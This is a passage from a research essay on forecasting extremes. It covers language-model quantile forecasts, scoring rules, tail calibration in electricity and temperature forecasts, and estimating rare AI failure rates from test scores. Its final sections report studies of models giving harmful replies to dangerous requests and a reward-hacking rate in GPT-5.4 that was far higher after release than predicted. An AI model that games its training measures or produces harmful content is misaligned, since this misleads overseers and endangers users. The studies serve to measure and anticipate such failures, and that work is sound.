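| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

### Five quantiles on series that grow and then break

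QuantSightBench suggests that newer models give better intervals, since coverage rose from one generation to the next at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that greater capability can make forecasts worse. They asked up to 29 models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities that tend to grow quickly and then stop or collapse. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and accuracy with the CRPS.

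The main test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) uses FreeCiv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The software plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report on the state of the world. The model then forecasts a civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven later dates, 30 to 210 turns ahead. To check that leading models could read the reports, Lee and colleagues also asked them questions about turn 60 itself, and the models made almost no errors.

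The table gives the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. The correlation would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse.

| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Games, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Games, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
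| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Simulated linear growth with a crash | +0.61 |

The last row is a control in which the series grows by a steady amount and then drops. The simulated epidemics instead grow exponentially until a public health measure slows transmission. More capable models forecast the control better, even when the drop was permanent, so a drop alone doesn't cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to fast growth followed by a break, but they didn't test fast growth that continues, so the evidence that the break is necessary is indirect. That evidence includes the games and measles, where more capable models did better over short periods, and influenza, which grew less explosively and showed no reversal.

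Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because a break had already happened in each, and a collection of failed booms will penalise any forecaster who gives weight to continued growth. They present the measles data, 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, as a fairer sample. But in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a November paper from the same team, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out that the measles test includes only sufficiently large outbreaks and uses data from the complete season to choose a starting point for each forecast before the peak. The test therefore can't show how often the reversal would occur in real forecasting.

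### The 90th percentile

Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to the upper tail by scoring each quantile separately. For a stated quantile q at level τ, the score, called the pinball loss, is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 per unit of underestimation and 0.1 per unit of overestimation. In the games, for the four quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at this percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. At the 10th percentile, the correlation hardly changed. The pattern was the same for measles.

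More capable models are better at recognising exponential growth and extend it further. This raises their 90th percentiles, but their 10th percentiles stay about where weaker models put them. When growth stops, the 90th percentile can be very far above the outcome.

The lower tail could still be wrong. In the June paper, Lee and colleagues mention that about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest horizons, five times as many as expected.

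### Naming the domain

Most of the real-world tests gave models only unlabelled numbers. A forecaster who knows that a series counts infections has good reason to expect a peak, so a label should help. The table shows how much the correlation rose when the prompt identified the data.

| Data | Change in correlation |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.88 |
| House prices | +0.86 |
| Measles | +0.36 |
| Simulated epidemics | +0.24 |
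| Hyperinflation | 0.00 |

The label changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation, even though models, when asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Forecasting Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high.

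A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Extended reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Merrill and colleagues reran three of the strongest models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series each, the models' average errors at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 5%.

These results are a reason for caution when asking a language model about AI catastrophes. A model can describe a reason growth might stop and still leave it out of its quantiles, so its explanation is poor evidence that the quantiles account for that reason.

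### One threshold and the whole range

More capable models can look better or worse on the same forecasts, depending on the scoring rule. Merrill and colleagues took the five-quantile forecasts for the four game quantities that often decline and calculated the probability each forecast gave to an outcome above the median result. More capable models did better on the Brier score at that single threshold, with a correlation of +0.50, but worse on the CRPS, which scores the whole range, with a correlation of −0.51.

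An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose measles cases total 200 in eight of ten seasons and 2,000 in the other two. A weak model always forecasts 200, while a strong model gives an 80% chance of 200 and a 20% chance of 100,000.

| | Average Brier score at 1,000 cases | Average Brier score at 10,000 cases | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.20 | 0 | 360 |
| Strong model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 4,208 |

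At 1,000 cases, the strong model's 20% is exactly right, so it scores better. At every threshold from 2,000 to 100,000, its forecast is still 20% when the true chance is zero. Each of these errors adds only 0.04 to the CRPS, but they accumulate over 98,000 possible thresholds.

This is Taleb's objection to threshold questions in measurable form, because the strong model gets the probability right but the severity badly wrong. It also shows that adding thresholds helps only if they go high enough. For measles, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. More capable models scored better at all nine but worse on the CRPS. Most of the extra error must have come from levels that few or no outbreaks reached, which a designer who sets thresholds from past events would never include.

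A model could score very well on questions about AI incidents that cause $1 million or $10 million in damage while assigning far too much probability to losses in the trillions. Most benchmarks of language model forecasting use yes-or-no questions and would not detect this error.

### How often and how far

The upper quantiles in both studies were too low most of the time, even though one study may seem to have found them too high. At the longest game horizon, only 61% of outcomes for the four declining quantities fell below the stated 90th percentile. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% did. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% in both cases, just as newer models had better coverage in QuantSightBench. The more capable models did this by giving higher upper quantiles, but on some series they overshot by so much that their average score got worse.

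The scales of the two scores widen the apparent disagreement. The interval score is closely related to the pinball loss, since for a 90% interval it equals 20 times the combined loss at the 5th and 95th percentiles. But Qin and Andriushchenko apply it to logarithms, whereas Merrill and colleagues measure errors in ordinary units such as cases. The difference can change which error looks worse, as the pinball losses for two stated 90th percentiles show:

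| Stated 90th percentile | Outcome | Loss in cases | Loss in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 9,990 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 810 | 2.07 |

In cases, the overestimate costs 12 times as much as the underestimate. In logarithms it costs a third as much.

Measuring error in ordinary units shows how many deaths or dollars a forecast was off by, but a few extreme answers can dominate a model's average. On the measles data at 16 weeks, three Mistral models had average errors of about 400 cases, while several more capable models averaged above 100,000. Excluding the three Mistral models weakened the correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, although it stayed negative whichever company's models Merrill and colleagues left out. In a separate test on a city simulator, Lee and colleagues found three nonsensical replies among 10,800, some in the wrong units. These raised the average error for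 one version of the prompt from 0.065 to 216.

Taking logarithms prevents this, but it gives the step from $1 billion to $10 billion of damage the same weight as the step from $1 to $10, which understates the errors that matter most for expected losses. Comparisons of models on tail forecasts should consider both how often outcomes exceed the upper quantile and by how much.

### Newer models in simulated worlds

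The November paper tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were released after the May study. Lee and colleagues used an epidemic simulator, FreeCiv and an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the same starting point with different random events, so they could compare a forecast with the spread of outcomes instead of a single result.

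More capable models gave better quantiles in all three simulators, with correlations of +0.82 for the cities, +0.59 for FreeCiv and +0.75 for the epidemics. In FreeCiv the correlation was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns, where Merrill and colleagues had found −0.36. Newer models may have overcome the problem, but the test also changed. It no longer included forecasts of treasuries, the quantity most prone to collapse, and it scored only the stated quantiles, without drawing a curve through them.

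The epidemic results fit the earlier finding that context can help. Merrill and colleagues gave models unlabelled case counts. In the new test, the models knew the disease's characteristics and forecast new infections in a region of 5,000 people, whose population set an obvious upper limit. Even then, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic formula that used the same information.

The upper quantiles were still too low. In FreeCiv at 150 turns, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the stated 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. Lee and colleagues found the same error in the historical measles data, where 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks. Labelling the measles data didn't correct this: on a smaller set of series tested both ways, the share rose from 85.5% without labels to 91.8% with them.

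Yes-or-no questions in the same simulators produced the opposite error. For rare events in the simulated cities, such as a nuclear meltdown, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv, the true probability averaged 2% and the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. An analyst could therefore conclude that language models underestimate or overestimate extremes, depending on the question format.

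The overestimates should be discounted somewhat because Lee and colleagues selected these questions for their low true probabilities. The models saw only a summary of each world, and a sensible forecaster with incomplete information will give some of these events more than 5%. A fairer test compares the models with a simple rule based on how often the same kind of event happened in other worlds. Sixteen models beat this rule in the cities and nine in FreeCiv, but the nine were the models that gave low probabilities to everything.

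The number of questions in a prompt also changed the answers. In a test with eight models and five cities, forecasts of rare events were too high by an average of 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question, 10 points with four questions and 7 points with 50. One cause was an example in the instructions, which showed the answer format with a probability of 0.65. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 in a quarter of the single-question prompts and in 2% of the prompts with two questions. Removing every answer of 0.65 reduced the error, but grouping questions still helped. Examples may have affected the public's answers about extinction in a similar way.

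These results don't cleanly compare the formats, because the rare events and the quantiles mostly concerned different things. The June version of the benchmark allows a better comparison, because Lee and colleagues match questions about a quantity with yes-or-no questions about the same quantity. For example, one question is how many cities a civilization called Komi will own on turn 240, and its partner is whether it will own more than 25. If a model's five quantiles imply a 10% chance of more than 25 cities but it answers 30% to the direct question, the 20-point gap is an effect of the format. Replaying the game many times would show which answer was closer to the actual frequency.

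### Beyond the last quantile

The upper bound of a 90% interval is the 95th percentile, while the highest of the five quantiles in the May study is the 90th. To calculate a CRPS, an analyst has to decide how to distribute the probability above the highest quantile. Merrill and colleagues connect the five points with straight lines but don't specify how they treat this 10% of the probability.

The analyst's choice of where to end the curve can remove most of a heavy tail. On the AI damage curve, the forecaster's 75th percentile is about $17 million and her 90th is about $80 million. If the analyst extends the last straight line to 100%, the curve ends at about $120 million. If he stops at the 90th percentile, it ends at about $80 million. Both curves assign zero probability to damage above $200 million, although the forecaster gives it a 5% chance.

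The reversal doesn't seem to depend on this choice. Merrill and colleagues also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each version continued each series of numbers ten times, and the researchers scored the spread of the ten continuations, with no curve to complete. On the simulated epidemics, the assistant training made errors at least ten times larger in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The larger assistant's typical error was about 4 × 10¹⁶ cases, in populations of at most a million. The training never increased errors that much on series with linear growth. Ten continuations provide almost no information about outcomes with a 1% chance.

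Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the pinball losses at the stated quantiles. This adds no invented tail, but the score then does not depend on the model's distribution above its highest stated quantile.

The highest percentile any of these tests reached was the 97.5th, the upper end of the 95% intervals that Qin and Andriushchenko requested from three models. On the forecaster's curve, that is $400 million, below the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. Simulators could test more extreme quantiles by replaying each world many times. In 1,000 replays, about ten outcomes should exceed a correct 99th percentile, so if many more exceed the model's figure, that figure is too low. About ten outcomes should also exceed correct 99th percentiles across 1,000 news questions, but each would come from a different question, so they can't show whether the model was wrong about any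 one of them.

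## Scores that miss tail errors in electricity and heat forecasts

Electricity markets and weather stations record many extremes every year, so researchers can check the tails of electricity and heat forecasts without a simulator. In both fields, some forecasts with similar overall scores have had very different tails.

### High prices in the British electricity market

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested several models on day-ahead forecasts of British electricity prices for all 8,759 hours of 2025. Each model gave 11 quantiles, and its 5th and 95th percentiles formed a 90% interval. The median price was £81 per megawatt-hour, and prices passed £200 in only 52 hours (0.6%).

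| Model | CRPS | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, hours above £200 | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | £6.52 | 89.3% | 6% (3 hours) | £37.40 |
| Quantile forest | £5.85 | 91.7% | 71% (37 hours) | £36.60 |
| Neural network | £5.59 | 89.5% | 12% (6 hours) | £32.50 |
| Neural network, recalibrated | not reported | 90.0% | 19% (10 hours) | £34.10 |
| Network and forest combined | £5.23 | 89.3% | 65% (34 hours) | £32.80 |

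These differences barely affect overall coverage, because 52 hours are such a small share of the year. A model that missed every one of them and covered 90% of the rest would still have an overall coverage of 89.5%. The differences weren't visible in the CRPS either, which was slightly better for the network than for the forest, though not statistically significantly so.

The forest builds its quantiles from actual prices in similar past hours, so earlier spikes stay in its forecasts. The network learns a smooth relationship from data that contain few spikes. Combining the two worked because the method sets separate weights at each quantile, and it gave the forest more weight in the tails and the network more in the middle. Recalibration shifts the bounds by the same amount in every hour, so it can't help predict which hours will spike.

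The forest can't forecast a price above the highest in its training data. Prices peaked at £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025, so a forest trained only on 2024 data would have given the 2025 peak zero probability.

The benchmark's 6% also looks worse than it is. Even a perfectly calibrated 95th percentile should be too low in 5% of hours, or about 438 hours a year, and these tend to include the highest prices. A forecaster who gave the same correct interval every day could have 90% coverage overall and none above £200. Agrawal and O'Sullivan chose their thresholds in advance, but the actual prices determined which hours counted. Their high-price coverage therefore mainly measures whether a model could tell which hours were risky, and a low figure doesn't prove that the model's probabilities were wrong.

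The pinball loss at the 95th percentile over all hours is a fairer comparison. It was £1.70 for the benchmark, £1.39 for the network, £1.22 for the forest and £1.15 for the combination. The forest's upper tail was better than the network's, but by a much smaller margin than 71% to 12%. The high-price hours also came in runs, with 13 of the year's 123 hours above £150 falling in a single week of January, so they count as fewer than 52 independent tests.

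### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Selecting cases by their outcome can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew the true distribution each time. The second gave the same long-run distribution every time. The third, the "extremist", shifted the perfect forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the long-run distribution. Lower scores are better.

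| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Same forecast every time | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

If people score forecasts only when the highest outcomes occur, a forecaster's best strategy is to put all her probability on those outcomes. For example, if people judged forecasts only after AI incidents that cost more than $1 billion, a forecaster who believes such damage has a 1% chance would do best to say 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that she faces no penalty for exaggerating in the meantime, because nobody evaluates the forecast until a disaster happens.

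Public debate often works this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists later won their appeal.

Grouping cases by the forecast avoids the bias. An analyst could take every hour in which a model gave at least a 10% chance of a price above £200 and count how often the price did go above £200. The threshold-weighted CRPS, in the last column of the table, also avoids it by including every outcome but adding up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen level. The perfect forecaster ranks first again on this score, but only just ahead of the one who never changes her forecast. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores don't necessarily reduce the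 data needed to detect a wrong tail. In one of their simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score was much better at detecting one when the threshold was extreme.

### Two tests on record heat

Tail calibration means that extremes occur as often as forecast and that their sizes match the forecast. Each condition has its own test. For a threshold t, the occurrence test divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, and the ratio should be 1.

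The severity test uses only the outcomes that passed t. For each outcome y, it calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

where F is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below a given level. The result is the outcome's position within the forecast's own tail, from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the far end. If the forecast sizes are right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Two forecasters who both give a 1% chance of AI damage above $1 billion would get the same result on the occurrence test, even if one uses α = 1 and the other uses α = 3. The severity test separates them because they expect different shares of incidents above $1 billion to reach $10 billion. The first forecaster expects one in ten, which puts a $10 billion incident at position 0.9 in the tail, and the second expects one in a thousand, which puts it at 0.999. Together, the two tests cover both probability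 and severity, which Taleb distinguishes.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied both tests to temperature forecasts for 2022 at about 350,000 points on land. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The physics ensemble in the table consists of 50 simulations by the European weather centre, and the corrected version adjusts it statistically using a normal curve. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

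| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS over the physics ensemble | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | none | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 25% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records occurred 48% more often than the physics ensemble predicted. The correction improved the overall score, but the corrected forecasts gave records about 39% too much probability. Even the thin tail of a normal curve was too heavy for record temperatures. For both AI models, the ratio of observed to forecast records was close to 1, and both also did well on the severity test.

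The last column shows the bias from judging forecasts only on disasters. By that measure, the corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI models, because a forecast that exaggerates the chance of records will miss few of them.

Even in this field, some rankings for extremes depended on which of two standard reconstructions of the year's temperatures Wessel and colleagues used. One reconstruction had 795,818 records and the other had 622,799, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations still supported the AI models' advantage.

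### The cost of training for the tail

Developers usually train such models to minimise an overall score, so tail calibration can depend on chance. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times to forecast British wind speeds, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had nearly equal CRPS, but their tails ranged from fairly well calibrated to badly miscalibrated.

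Wessel and colleagues then tried two changes to the training of three kinds of model. One added a direct penalty for poor tail calibration. The other gave extra weight to the CRPS above 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the observations exceeded. The table compares the results with those from ordinary training.

| Model | Change to training | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
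|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Simple linear model | Extra weight | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of curve | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network with a fixed type of curve | Extra weight | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network that generates samples | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
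| Neural network that generates samples | Extra weight | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The 187% increase is less alarming than it looks because the linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, extra weight was usually the better choice, since it gave most of the benefit with little loss of overall accuracy. Penalising errors in severity alone made the forecasts much worse in other ways because the models could then get the frequency of extremes wrong. Wessel and colleagues wanted to try higher thresholds but didn't have enough data.

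### Why a missing tail costs so little

The arithmetic of the Brier score explains much of this. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's error raises her expected Brier score by only the square of its size, because the rest of the score is unavoidable. If she says zero when the true probability is 0.1%, the error adds 0.001², or one millionth. Her expected logarithmic score in the same case is infinite.

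| True probability | Stated probability | Expected cost, Brier score | Expected cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | one in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.000001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% but must report either 0% or 1% should report 0%, because rounding up adds 81 times as much to her expected penalty as rounding down. The average advantage of reporting 0.1% instead of 0% would reach twice its standard error only after about 16,000 independent questions. The logarithmic score treats the two kinds of tail error more evenly, but a single event that a forecaster had given a probability of zero would ruin her average permanently, which is why Metaculus sets a minimum probability.

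The CRPS has the same weakness because it adds up Brier scores across thresholds. Suppose the forecaster of AI damage gives the right probability for every level up to a maximum of $100 billion, and a colleague copies her curve but gives no probability to damage above $1 billion. At each threshold above $1 billion, his expected Brier score is higher than hers by the square of the probability he left out. These increases add up to about $99,000, while her expected CRPS is about $80 million. His change raises the expected score by roughly 0.1% but removes outcomes that account for $46 million of expected damage.

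A tail that is far too high can worsen the CRPS much more than a missing tail can, as it did for the language models that extended exponential growth. The CRPS is therefore much more useful for detecting wildly exaggerated tails than missing ones.

### A limit on every score

Designing a better score can't fully solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no score can make the true tail index a forecaster's uniquely best answer. Their argument starts by mixing two distributions with tail indices α = 1 and α = 3. Any amount of the first, however small, eventually dominates the far tail, so the mixture's index is 1.

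Suppose a score did reward the true index. The answer 1 would then have the better expected score for the first distribution, and 3 would have the better one for the second. The expected score for a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores for its two parts, so the advantage of answering 1 shrinks as the share of the first distribution shrinks, and at some point the two answers tie. The correct answer at that point is still 1, but it scores no better than 3, so the score fails to reward the true index.

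Scores can miss tail errors even when forecasters report the whole distribution. Suppose the true distribution has an exponential tail, and a forecaster reports it correctly except for mixing in a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 at a weight of one in a million. Far enough into the tail, her probabilities are too high by an arbitrarily large factor, yet her expected logarithmic score worsens by at most about one millionth. Brehmer and Strokorb show that such errors can leave the expected score almost unchanged under any proper scoring rule, provided that the expected scores are finite.

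Their proof concerns the tail infinitely far out, which most decisions don't depend on. With enough outcomes, an analyst can score a forecast's 99th percentile or its probability of damage above $1 billion, but obtaining those outcomes is harder. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

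### Tests on smaller AI incidents

There is no such sample for AI catastrophes. The severity test requires several events beyond the threshold, and the occurrence test requires even more. Suppose AI incidents were 1.48 times as frequent as forecast, the same error the physics ensemble made for record heat. The table uses the damage forecaster's probabilities to show how many independent forecasts it would take for an error that size to reach two standard errors.

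| Damage above | Forecast probability | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 15% | about 100 |
| $200 million | 5% | about 330 |
| $1 billion | 1% | about 1,700 |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | about 170,000 |

At one forecast a year, collecting enough for even the first row would take a century. Researchers could go faster by asking for a full damage curve for each of 25 industries every quarter, producing 100 forecasts a year. These forecasts wouldn't be fully independent, because a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses in many industries at once. Researchers would also need an agreed way to measure damage, and AI losses are harder to define than temperatures, as the Delphi study's questions about cybercrime showed.

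Tests on incidents of $1 million or $10 million could still expose bad forecasters. If such incidents occur three times as often as someone predicted, or are regularly larger than her curve implies, we have little reason to trust her forecast for $1 billion incidents. The tests could also show whether a panel's mean or median is more accurate, and whether a particular format makes people overstate moderate losses.

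Passing them would be much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Lam and Mottet showed that even perfect knowledge of a distribution's body leaves its tail almost undetermined. The largest AI disasters may also have causes that small incidents don't share. The quantile forest did well on price spikes that resembled earlier ones, but it could not assign any probability to prices above the highest in its training data.

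## Extrapolating rare failures of AI systems from test scores

Test results accumulate much faster than AI incidents, because developers can run a model on a million prompts before releasing it. After release, the model may answer billions of prompts, so its worst failures may never have appeared in the test. The format of the results partly determines how much the developer can infer about these failures. Results are usually a count of failures, but they can instead be continuous risk scores, which measure how close the model came to failing on each prompt.

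### What zero failures allow

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember the same approximation whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. For an AI model, zero failures in a million trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in a million, or 30,000 failures over ten billion uses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a stricter version of the bound at 99% confidence, which raises the limit to 5.3 in a million. The lower limit is zero in both cases, so the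 result is also compatible with no failures at all.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of a failure that such a test would miss. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million would probably get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred of them.

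Counting still works well for failures that are common enough to appear in tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply and counts the misbehaviour. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

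They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above the rate they could detect, about 0.003%. A failure just under that rate would still happen almost 300,000 times in ten billion uses.

### One reply or ten thousand

A pass-or-fail test usually records one reply per prompt, but a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave only their most likely reply. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

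A pass-or-fail test will almost always give the same result for a request that gets a harmful reply once in 5,000 tries and one that never does. The probability of a harmful reply can distinguish the two before any failure occurs. If the harmful reply is one particular sentence, a tester can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it, even if that probability is one in a billion. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of those that make up the sentence gives the probability of the whole reply.

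### From test scores to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

1. For each of m test prompts, measure the probability p that the model replies harmfully.
2. Convert it to a risk score, ψ = −log(−log p). This rises with p and has no upper limit, whereas p stops at 1.
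3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should reach the highest score, two in 1,000 the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the exceedance probability, log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

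A straight line at step 4 is the exponential case (ξ = 0) of the generalized Pareto result, so the method assumes the shape of the tail on the score's scale instead of estimating it from the data.

The table illustrates the arithmetic with two invented systems, each tested on 1,000 prompts. For simplicity, each system's line passes through only two points, given in the first two rows. The other rows are forecasts.

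| How rare the prompt is | Chance of a harmful reply, system A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 126 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.7% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 in ten billion | 45% | 1 in 7,500 |

Both systems would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures, so a report of only the failure count would make them look equally safe. But if the lines held for all prompts, ten billion uses would produce about 1,300 harmful replies from system A and about one from system B. The risk score distinguishes them because it shows how quickly the danger grows from the 1-in-100 prompt to the 1-in-1,000 prompt.

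The last row extends the line to prompts ten million times rarer than the rarest in the test, so small errors in the scores change the forecast a great deal. If system A's 1-in-1,000 prompt had a failure probability of one in ten million instead of one in a million, the forecast for the 1-in-a-million prompt would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 chemical and biological dangers. The harmful reply was a fixed sentence, such as one naming the ingredients of chlorine gas. They tested four older models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. They used the scores of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent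 to fitting a lognormal curve to −log p.

| | Line through the top ten scores | Curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability, average error | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of it that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

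The curve did worse because typical prompts largely determined its tail, a problem that also affects curves fitted to an expert's median and outer percentiles. The straight line was better on every measure, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

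The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, but the curve through all the scores barely improved.

A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of failure, since a model can give the same dangerous advice in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted those that contained a key ingredient or technique. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. These failure probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, so the forecasts had less room to be wrong by orders of magnitude.

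None of the experiments forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test and deployment prompts always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but they haven't shown that it does.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically why these forecasts go wrong. For the highest score in deployment, apart from a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail,

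forecast − actual score = noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of input

The noise comes from fitting a line to a few random scores. Measured in units of the tail's steepness, the noise has the same distribution for every model. When the line is fitted to ten scores, the noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the top score in a test is on average rarer than the one-in-m position the method assigns it. A different rule for assigning positions can remove this bias but not the random scatter.

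Curvature makes the line overshoot when the tail is lighter than exponential on the score's scale and fall short when it is heavier. The last term arises when the test happens to miss a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

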